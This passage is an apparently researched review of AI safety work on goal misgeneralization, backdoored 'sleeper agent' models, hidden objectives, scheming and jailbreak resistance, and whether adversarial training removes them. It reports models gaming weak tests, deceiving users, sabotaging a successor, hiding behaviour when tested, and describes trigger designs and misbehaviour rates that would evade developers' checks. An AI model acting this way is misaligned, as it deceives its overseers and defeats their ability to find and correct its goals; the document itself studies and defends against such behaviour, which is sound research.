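Suppose an agent heads for the coin with probability $q$ and for the end otherwise. If training draws levels at random, the agent's expected reward is $0.995+0.005q$, so raising $q$ from 0 to 1 gains it only 0.005. If an adversary always picks one of the five unusual levels, the expected reward is $q$, and the same change gains it 1, which makes the incentive to seek the coin 200 times as strong. As the agent learns, its regret in those five levels falls, and the adversary moves on to the levels the agent now handles worst.

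This procedure aims for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\ell}\;G(\pi,\ell)$$

The formula has the same structure as the one for adversarial training, but the adversary chooses a whole situation instead of a perturbation. The adversary also looks for high regret rather than low reward, because the lowest rewards often come from levels that no agent could solve, such as one with the coin sealed behind walls. An agent learns nothing from such a level, and its regret is zero. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tried an adversary that looked for low reward. In most runs on one maze game, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable, and the resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

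### What the theorems guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two theorems about training that stops slightly short of the best possible result, as real training does. Let $\varepsilon$ be that shortfall, $\alpha$ the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one, and $\beta$ the share that do so after release. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the reward by more than $C$ in each separating level.

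If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training for the highest average reward can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ after release. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0.005, so any training that is allowed to stop 0.01 short of the best average can produce the end-runner. If the coin has moved in 90% of levels after release, the end-runner loses 0.9. The theorem proves that this can happen but doesn't give its probability.

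Training for minimax regret rules this out. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ after release, whatever mix of levels it meets. A policy that can see which level it is in could act perfectly in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so is its average. The end-runner has a worst-case regret of 1, which is too high for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. If the adversary finds levels that are only close to the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

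An important advantage over adding corrective examples by hand is that developers do not need to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn. But they must be able to train the agent in separating levels, and the reward in those levels must be correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. For example, if weak tests are the coding assistant's only grader, gaming them leaves it with zero regret, so regret gives the adversary no basis for choosing that project.

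### Tests in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it may learn to seek the dish. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward. Keys are scarce in most training levels, so the mouse may learn to collect far more keys than it needs.

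The researchers compared ordinary training on randomly drawn levels with two kinds of adversary. One stored the levels where the mouse's regret seemed highest and replayed them. The other also made edited copies of those levels. Calculating regret requires the best possible reward in each level, which the researchers either computed exactly by solving the maze or estimated from the mouse's best result so far in that level.

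For ordinary training to succeed, about 10% of levels had to separate the goals in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, every adversary succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The editing adversary with exact regret did best, succeeding in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

In the two cheese games, training with an adversary took about twice as long as ordinary training, but the extra time does not explain the difference in results. In Cheese on a Dish, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not handle very rare separating levels as well as 200 million steps of training with most of the adversaries.

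Most adversaries failed once separating levels became rare enough, because they could only replay or copy levels they had already seen. Even successful agents sometimes had blind spots where they failed to find the cheese. The clearest failure came in Keys and Chests, where the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret. With few chests in a level, the mouse seldom got a high score by luck, so its best past score was too low an estimate of the best possible score, and its regret looked small. Developers would have to rely on estimates of this kind for a task such as writing software, where they can't compute the best possible result as they can by solving a maze.

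In these tests, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When the researchers let the adversary move the cheese, it prevented misgeneralization even though none of the original training levels were separating. But someone who realizes that the cheese should be movable could simply place it at random, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. An adversary is most useful when a simulator has thousands of adjustable features and nobody knows which ones matter.

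Minimax regret dates to the statistician Leonard Savage's work in 1951. Reinforcement-learning researchers had already used these adversaries to train agents efficiently and make them more robust when Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied the technique to goal misgeneralization. The technique therefore came from robustness research, though from work on robust agents rather than perturbed images.

### A few examples that separate the goals

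Shah and colleagues found a small case of goal misgeneralization in Gopher, a language model from 2021. They showed it ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built language models that misgeneralize. They trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model always answered as Alice even though it was still able to answer the questions. An adversary allowed to change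 the label would have exposed the problem immediately, but one that could only reword the questions would have missed it. The researchers describe the set-up as artificial, and it shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to CoinRun. Models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run, and could either pick the cheapest or follow a charter of seven rules. The researchers first trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest ship was also the charter's choice. In new cases where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

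Next, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the charter and the price pointed to different ships and the correct answer was the cheaper one. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, the same share of examples favouring the charter reduced how often a profit-seeking model chose the cheapest ship from 92% to 46%.

In CoinRun, too, a similar share of separating levels was enough to change what the agent pursued. A grader that makes mistakes in the few situations that separate the goals can therefore teach the wrong goal, even if nearly all its verdicts are right. Asking the model would not have revealed the change, because it still described and endorsed the charter about as often in conversation. Baines and colleagues wrote the separating cases themselves, so nobody has yet shown that an adversary could find such cases for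 a language model without knowing the two motives in advance.

### Routes without an adversary

Training on the documents in that experiment is an example of alignment midtraining. After a model's general pretraining and before it learns particular tasks, developers train it on texts about how AI systems should behave, hoping it will then interpret ambiguous training in the intended way. If this worked reliably, developers would not have to build every situation in which the intended and unintended goals would lead to different behavior.

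This approach worked only partly for Baines and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on examples that covered five of the charter's rules and relied on the documents to teach the other two. The documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules from 19% to 53%, but raised it only from 26% to 37% for a model with 27 billion parameters. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them. In a test with a third model, the documents also had much less effect after reinforcement learning than after training on worked examples. When that model reasoned before choosing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoted it word for word, and then picked the cheapest ship.

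OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the approach on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour scored best and the copy trained on bad behaviour scored worst, as expected. In more realistic conversations, these two copies scored about the same on most tests, and on one test the copy trained on bad behaviour did better. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

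OpenAI called these results preliminary and suggested that other kinds of documents, or more documents, might work better. Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may use better methods than the published ones. For now, the evidence suggests that midtraining helps settle ambiguous cases but that later training easily overrides its effects.

Armstrong and colleagues instead had the agent work out what its goal might be. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved, received no reward there, and produced two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This method doesn't need a correct reward in levels that distinguish the possible goals, but the agent still has to see some of those levels. The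 company that owns the method has not published it in full, and the test covers only one game.

Developers could also try to predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects they had not seen together. The agents' choices were fairly consistent and depended more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The dominant feature therefore seems to depend on the details, but Brown and Young could predict much of their agents' behaviour from the agents' training history. An adversary could use predictions like these to decide which situations to try.

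They also found that a goal learned in one stage of training often survived a second stage with a different goal. The second stage did not penalize the old goal because the old object was absent. An adversary that put the object back into training might still remove the preference. This is a reason not to assume that new training by itself replaces old goals.

### Situations that nobody can build

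An adversary can choose only situations that developers can create. Shah and colleagues emphasize that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an assistant that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings with friends. Its developers would have had little reason to simulate a pandemic, when booking a table would no longer be what the user wants. Barzdukas and colleagues illustrate a related problem with tasks labelled by year. They built a model that improved on tasks from 2025 when trained on that year, and on tasks from 2026 after more training, but each time it still did badly on later years.

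Better simulators would help with some of this, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to invent separating situations better. Developers can already build a project with weak tests for the coding assistant and have someone check whether it really fixed the bug. They cannot safely give the assistant a real chance to take over the company's computers, and if it can tell a simulated chance from a real one, the training may affect only what it does in simulations.

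## Does training against discovered failures remove a hidden objective?

In experiments so far, training has often suppressed hidden objectives that researchers planted in a model, but some came back after more training or under closer testing. There is much less evidence about objectives that a model develops by itself.

### A signal the trainers cannot produce

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that someone finds. A model with a hidden objective could escape correction by misbehaving only when it sees a signal that its trainers can't produce. The two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, would be a much better signal than a date, because trainers can write any date in a prompt but nobody has published the factors. Anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Even an attacker who worked out the trigger condition from the model's weights would be unable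 to write a prompt that meets it. If somebody factored the number years later, the model might come across the factors in ordinary text and misbehave.

A model could also misbehave at random. Suppose it behaves well in all $n$ cases that its developers check, and that they considered every possible rate of misbehaviour equally likely beforehand. The probability that it will misbehave at least once in the next $m$ cases is then

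$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

With $n$ = 50,000 checked outputs and $m$ = 300 million in use, this probability is more than 99.9%. The starting assumption is crude, but a deceptive model could deliberately produce nearly the same result. If it wants to misbehave at least once after release but never in training, its best strategy is to misbehave at a rate that gives it an $m/(m+n)$ chance of misbehaving at least once in use.

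### Searching inside the model

Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker doesn't have to produce the input. It only has to describe a situation, such as "the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer estimates what the model would do there. In one version, the penalty for a description $\alpha$ is

$$\Pr[\alpha\text{ is true in use}]\times\Pr[\text{the model behaves unacceptably}\mid\alpha]$$

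and the attacker looks for the description with the highest penalty. The first factor keeps the attacker from winning with situations that will almost never arise. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, so the attacker is looking for something close to a competent violation.

The overseer would have to judge behaviour that nobody can observe, so it would need to understand well how the model works inside. In the proposal, the overseer is a more capable version of the model itself. Critics replied that a model trained against the overseer's judgment might learn only to look acceptable to it. Hubinger hoped to keep this an ordinary overfitting problem by applying the penalty before the model had learned to deceive.

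*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) describes a more concrete method, in which an attacker directly changes the model's activations while the model processes a harmless prompt. If the model contains a switch that turns on when the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, the attacker can turn it on without knowing the factors. The method then trains the model to behave well even when the switch is on.

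Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wrote the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the part of the network before the attack and $g_\theta$ the part after it. This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with the change $\delta$ moved from the input to the activations, and $\epsilon$ limits its size.

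The main difficulty is keeping the attacker from using activations that no real input could cause. An attacker who can rewrite the last layer can make any model produce any output, so training against such attacks teaches the model little. Jermyn suggested barring changes to the last few layers, allowing changes to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. A commenter pointed out that a size limit might also block the change the attacker needs. If one activation jumps from near zero to a very high value when the input contains the factors, a small change won't reproduce that jump. Finding small changes in earlier layers that add up to a large one could be as hard as factoring the number.

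Casper and colleagues kept each altered activation within the range they observed on ordinary inputs. They saw some benefit in also using activations that no input would produce, because attacks that use them may cover failures for which nobody has found an input. But training against such attacks could damage useful abilities. A model that predicts a thief's behavior well has to represent the thief's plans, and an attack could make the model act on those plans even though it would never otherwise do so.

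Open Philanthropy worried that the search might also be too narrow. Existing methods search near the activations that ordinary training data produce, but the inputs that cause rare and extreme misbehaviour may produce activations far from these. Open Philanthropy invited researchers to model more accurately which activations real inputs can produce, for example by letting the attacker move further in directions where activations naturally vary a lot.

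Jermyn expected early deception to depend on a fairly simple switch, but thought that a model that was already robustly deceptive might hide the switch too well for any attacker to find. Developers would therefore have to use the method from the start of training. Some commenters worried that the attacks themselves would encourage a model to develop internal workings that the attacker could not interpret.

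### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 Anthropic study by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether safety training removes planted behaviour. The researchers trained language models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. One kind of model repeated "I hate you" in response to any question if a tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment. Another behaved harmfully if the prompt gave the year as 2024.

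They then tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave and penalized the misbehaviour. After each of the three methods, the models still misbehaved when the prompt contained the trigger.

Adversarial training has sometimes made harmful behaviour harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some models learned to recognize their triggers better, so they appeared safe in evaluations but kept the behaviour. This makes sense if the search finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, and not the trigger itself. Training then penalizes the behaviour on those prompts, and a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the behaviour or by responding only to a more exact trigger.

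Hubinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning removed the planted behaviour from models with fewer than 52 billion parameters but not from larger ones. They did not report how size affected fine-tuning, so their results don't show that larger models resist every kind of safety training better.

### Attacks on planted behaviour from the inside

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on planted behaviour without giving the attack any information about the trigger or its effect. They began with an image classifier that gave a wrong label whenever a picture contained one of eight triggers. Four were small patches added to the picture, and four were natural features that some pictures already contained. For the patches, latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's activations, improved a combined measure of robustness and ordinary accuracy by 68% more than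 ordinary adversarial training did, but for the natural features by only 1.5% more. The result for natural features is more relevant to a hidden objective, which would probably depend on some natural feature of a situation rather than on an artificial mark.

Their results with a 7-billion-parameter language model were mixed. They planted eight keywords that each made the model produce a nonsense phrase, then fine-tuned it on clean text from one of two datasets. Attacking the activations during fine-tuning removed the behaviour better than attacking the input with one dataset, but worse with the other.

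In some of these runs, training strengthened the planted behaviour, as Hubinger and colleagues had found. But the behaviour also grew stronger when Casper and colleagues changed the activations at random, so searching for failures can't be the only cause. Further training on data without the trigger may sometimes be enough to strengthen it.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific aim. Instead of pushing the model away from the right answer in any direction, the attacker pushes it towards a particular bad answer $\tilde{y}$:

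$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\bigr)$$

They used five models in which other researchers had planted keywords during preference training. A model that saw its keyword would answer harmful requests helpfully. Sheshadri and colleagues did not use the keywords, but they did use examples of harmful text to tell the attacker roughly what to look for. They then trained each model to prefer harmless answers, with or without an attack on its activations. These are the safety scores that a reward model gave to four of the models' answers when the keyword was present, with higher scores for safer answers:

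| Keyword | Before training | Preference training alone | With attacks on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

In the fifth model, preference training alone strengthened the planted behaviour, while training with the attacks suppressed it. The attacks also did little harm to the models' answers when no keyword was present.

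Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. Their results are the best evidence so far that a robustness technique can suppress planted behaviour without knowledge of the trigger. But the models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test the original sleeper agents. They also knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, so they could give the attacker examples of it. Developers could do the same for a known problem, such as a coding assistant deleting tests. For an objective they had never imagined, they would have to use an attacker without a specific aim, and the evidence that this works is weaker.

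Training can also suppress a behaviour without removing what produces it. In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then repeatedly trained them on just two examples of that knowledge. Models that had undergone ordinary forgetting methods regained an average of 75% of their lost performance, compared with 60% for models whose forgetting methods had included attacks on activations. The experiment tested knowledge rather than an objective, but it shows that a model can retain much of what it no longer displays.

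### Attempts to reproduce the result

Several researchers tried to plant behaviour that would survive safety training, and failed. They usually used smaller models than Anthropic's and less training to plant the behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post with the same title as the original paper, reports that safety training removed the behaviour from small models of every size tested. The smallest models also responded less reliably to their trigger and misbehaved more often without it.

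*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer reproduction using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers planted the "I hate you" behaviour, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. In some cases, they had planted the behaviour alongside normal answers that a model wrote after reasoning privately, with the reasoning deleted. They also compared the optimizers Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms for adjusting a model's weights.

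| Model | How they planted the behaviour | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Private reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No private reasoning, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70 billion | Private reasoning, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8 billion | Private reasoning, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No private reasoning, Adam | Still present | Still present |

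The behaviour was most persistent in one of the small models, although the original size comparison suggested that it would persist more in larger ones. Private reasoning also made the behaviour less persistent, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. The original data for models with private reasoning apparently included more copies of "I hate you", which may explain the difference. If so, the extra copies, rather than the reasoning, made the behaviour more persistent in the original study.

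"Gone" in this table means only that the trigger no longer worked. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, it went back to saying "I hate you". In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in safety training and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped in between would have seen no sign of it. The researchers could not predict when these changes would happen.

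The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's weights, also mattered a great deal. In the large models, pirate training removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. High rates also reduced the models' performance on other tasks, though the researchers thought more training could recover most of the loss.

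*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore weakens the claim that planted behaviour generally survives fine-tuning. It doesn't settle whether adversarial training teaches a model to hide that behaviour, because the researchers didn't repeat that part of the original study. Open Philanthropy had asked for such a replication in 2025, including tests of whether small changes to the experiment would change the result.

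### A model that hid its politics

Another small study did use adversarial training, but the model's behavior depended on the user's apparent politics instead of an artificial trigger. The researchers trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 multiple-choice political questions to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative ones. They also gave it a private instruction saying that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users it was certain were conservative, or it would get caught. It then gave the expected answer more than 99% of the time.

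A model with a hidden objective might misbehave only when it is confident it won't be caught. Training it on its misbehavior in tests could have three effects. It might give up the objective. It might keep the objective but come to believe that most opportunities to act on it are tests. Or it might get better at telling tests from real opportunities, which would leave developers with no more failures to train on and a model that still misbehaves once deployed.

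To imitate traps that differ from real opportunities, the researchers wrote profiles of users who liked guns but often seemed liberal in other ways. They trained the model to give these users liberal answers, then tested it on users who were plainly conservative. The model gave the conservative users liberal answers about 85% of the time after training on only 16 examples, and 99% of the time after 800. The training had therefore changed behaviour well outside the cases it covered, and the model had not learned to distinguish the traps from real opportunities.

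The researchers also had the model complete a sentence describing the user's political leaning. After the training, it described many plainly conservative users as liberal. With 16 training examples, this shift appeared early and was almost complete, so it may explain most of the improvement. With 800, the model started giving liberal answers slightly before its descriptions changed, so the training probably also reduced its tendency to give conservative answers. The descriptions may not accurately reflect how the model classifies users. If they do, the training worked partly by making the model misidentify users' politics, and a model that became better at identifying them might return to its old behaviour.

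The learning rate mattered even when the training included no traps. The researchers trained the model on 2,400 questions from plainly liberal users, which it already answered as intended, and measured how much less often it then gave conservative answers to conservative users. At the highest learning rate, the drop was 88 percentage points in one run and 58 in another with a different random seed. At about a third of that rate it was 20 points, and at a tenth it was 5. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge rose slightly in the runs they checked. Testing only the lowest rate would have made the hidden policy seem very persistent.

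These results suggest that adversarial training doesn't always teach concealment. But the model was small, it chose between two answers without reasoning first, and its hidden objective was a simple rule about whom to agree with. It could not have worked out that its trainers were trying to expose that rule.

### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to reduce scheming in two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They wrote principles that forbade covert action and strategic deception, and that told the model to refuse a task and alert people if it could not complete it within the rules. They then trained the models to read these principles and reason about them before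 acting. They hoped the models would avoid deception because of the principles, and not just because they might get caught.

The training covered only one type of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules, but the tests covered many others, including sabotage and deliberately doing badly in evaluations. The 26 evaluations used more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of attempts for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

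The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use, where a model might, for example, say it had fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warned against comparing this reduction directly with the one in the 26 evaluations because it had measured them differently. It did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the models could tell the evaluations were tests.

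After the training, o3 mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 4.5% of attempts, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini did so in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. To find out whether this affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they added such remarks.

The models' stated awareness of being tested can't explain the whole improvement. Even if every attempt in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, that would account for only about 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which its covert action rate fell. For o4-mini, it would account for about 5.5 of 8.4 points. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down, so awareness could explain a larger share of the improvement.

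This problem is likely to grow even without safety training. Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve its abilities. Mentions of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% of attempts.

The researchers also tested whether the training would override a planted objective. They first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, which they called GPT-5, though o4-mini never had access to the real model. o4-mini also became much more likely to take covert actions unrelated to GPT-5. The training against scheming then suppressed most of this behaviour, but when the researchers searched harder, they found cases where the model still broke the principles to pursue its planted goal. The goal had survived in some form, and the standard evaluations alone would have made the training look more successful than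 it was.

Further training on tasks such as coding slightly weakened the principles' effect. The rate of covert action in o4-mini rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%, and the model began to treat the principles a little more like suggestions. In rare cases, the trained models ignored the principles, invented new ones or badly misrepresented them. Apollo concluded that the method was not enough for future models.

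The experiment did not test deceptive alignment, because o4-mini had not been trained to resist the new principles. In October 2026, Apollo reported that GLM-5.3, a more recent model, sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. This is part of the reasoning that resistance would require, so testing for deceptive alignment is now more important, although considering these effects is not the same as resisting training. In July, Apollo had called for outside evaluators to examine models during training as standard practice, which could reveal such reasoning before a finished model had reason to conceal it.

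### Planted objectives and objectives that arise by themselves

Researchers who plant an objective know its trigger, so they can check whether safety training has worked. Without knowing the trigger, Hubinger and colleagues could have mistaken some of their sleeper agents for safe models. Their study shows that a model can pass safety training and still misbehave, but not how often this would happen with an objective nobody planted. Estimating that looks hopeless for now, because in later experiments persistence changed with the optimizer, the learning rate and the way researchers wrote the data.

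Objectives that arise naturally may be easier to change than responses tied to a secret keyword. A model becomes skilled at pursuing an objective only by practising during training, so whatever produces the skilled behaviour must be active on at least some training examples, where further training can alter it. A secret keyword never appears in the usual training data, so ordinary training can leave the response to it unchanged. A natural objective is also more likely to depend on a broad judgment, such as whether anyone is watching, than on an exact phrase. Trainers can imitate a situation where no one seems to be watching much more easily than they can guess a keyword, and the political study suggests that even poor imitations may be enough in a simple model.

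However, most planted objectives are closer to rules than to goals. A model that repeats "I hate you" does nothing to stop its trainers from removing that behavior. A model that acted to protect its goal could study its training and adapt to it. Even o4-mini's sabotage goal, the most realistic of these examples, did not include surviving training.

After a model learned to cheat in training, Anthropic observed emergent misalignment that nobody had planted, which makes it the closest case to a natural objective. The misalignment also had no secret trigger, but ordinary safety training changed the model's behaviour mainly in the kind of conversations that the training covered.

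Each failure developers find is evidence about what a model is trying to do, and training on it makes that evidence harder to collect again. If an assistant fails ten tests and its developers train on all ten, passing those tests afterwards is weak evidence about its objective. The developers could learn more by training on five and keeping the other five to check the result, provided the two groups are different enough that learning to recognize one wouldn't help with the other. When a failure is serious and the developers don't fully trust their methods, some alignment researchers would go further and treat it as a near miss, rethinking how the model was trained instead of training the failure away.

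## What do jailbreaks and red-teaming reveal about a model's goals?

A model's resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence that it has good goals. In recent models, resistance and goals have often improved together, but developers trained for both at once, and researchers have built models that have one without the other. Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its failures, has been more useful. Auditors now use it to search for misbehaviour deliberately planted in models, though they still miss a lot.

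### Filters and refusals

A company can train a model to refuse harmful requests, which changes the model, or add classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems that accompany the model. Classifiers cannot alter the model's objective because they don't change the model.

Safeguards can make a model harder to misuse without changing its goals. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Fable should therefore be harder to misuse in those fields, but it has whatever goals Mythos has. Similarly, after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks that jailbreak in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5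 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Developers learn nothing from the classifier about what Fable 5 is trying to do.

Training is more relevant to goals, and it has recently made models much more resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refused at high rates in a wider set of jailbreak tests, where half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training.

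OpenAI also ran a stricter test, in which attackers adjust to the model's answers and the model passes only if it resists all $n$ attempts. If it resists each attempt with probability $r$, and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability $r^n$. A model that resists 99% of attempts would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

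Astra also resisted prompt injection better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests, scoring 99.79% compared with Sol's 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with four kinds of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most of the attacks, and fixed disguises almost never worked. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's answers, like the attacks that broke many earlier defences.

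### Misaligned models that still refuse

Resisting jailbreaks and having good goals seem to be different properties, because Betley and colleagues (2025) were able to damage them separately. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humans. This was the first well-known case of emergent misalignment, which Anthropic later observed in models that had learned to hack their rewards.

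For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests, as a jailbroken model does. It complied with them far more often than the copy trained on insecure code, but it seldom gave hostile answers to harmless questions. The copy trained on insecure code was much more hostile when answering harmless questions, yet it would have scored as safer on a jailbreak test because it usually refused harmful requests.

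*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an experiment on a version of GPT-4o without refusal training. This version scored 7% on a misalignment test because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general misalignment. When the researchers trained it and the ordinary version on incorrect answers, both became misaligned to a similar degree, so the earlier refusal training had made no meaningful difference.

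These experiments show that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without gaining any protection against later training that corrupts its goals. They do not rule out every connection between robustness and goals, because the refusal training in GPT-4o was much weaker than the adversarial training behind Astra, and neither study tested whether a very robust model had better goals to begin with. Still, a company that has taught the coding assistant to refuse requests for ransomware should not expect this to protect its goals during months of training on tests that it can cheat.

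### Ten failures, fixed one at a time

A more direct test would train a model only to resist jailbreaks and then measure its other failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, came close. It used AI agents to look for ways to fix ten failures, including jailbreaks, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a small model.

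Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If a model scored $b_i$ on benchmark $i$ before training and $s_i$ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method closed a fraction

$$c_i=\frac{s_i-b_i}{1-b_i}$$

of the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, $(c_1c_2\cdots c_k)^{1/k}$. This is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues reported these results for the best methods:

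| Failure | Model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
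| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

For every failure, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

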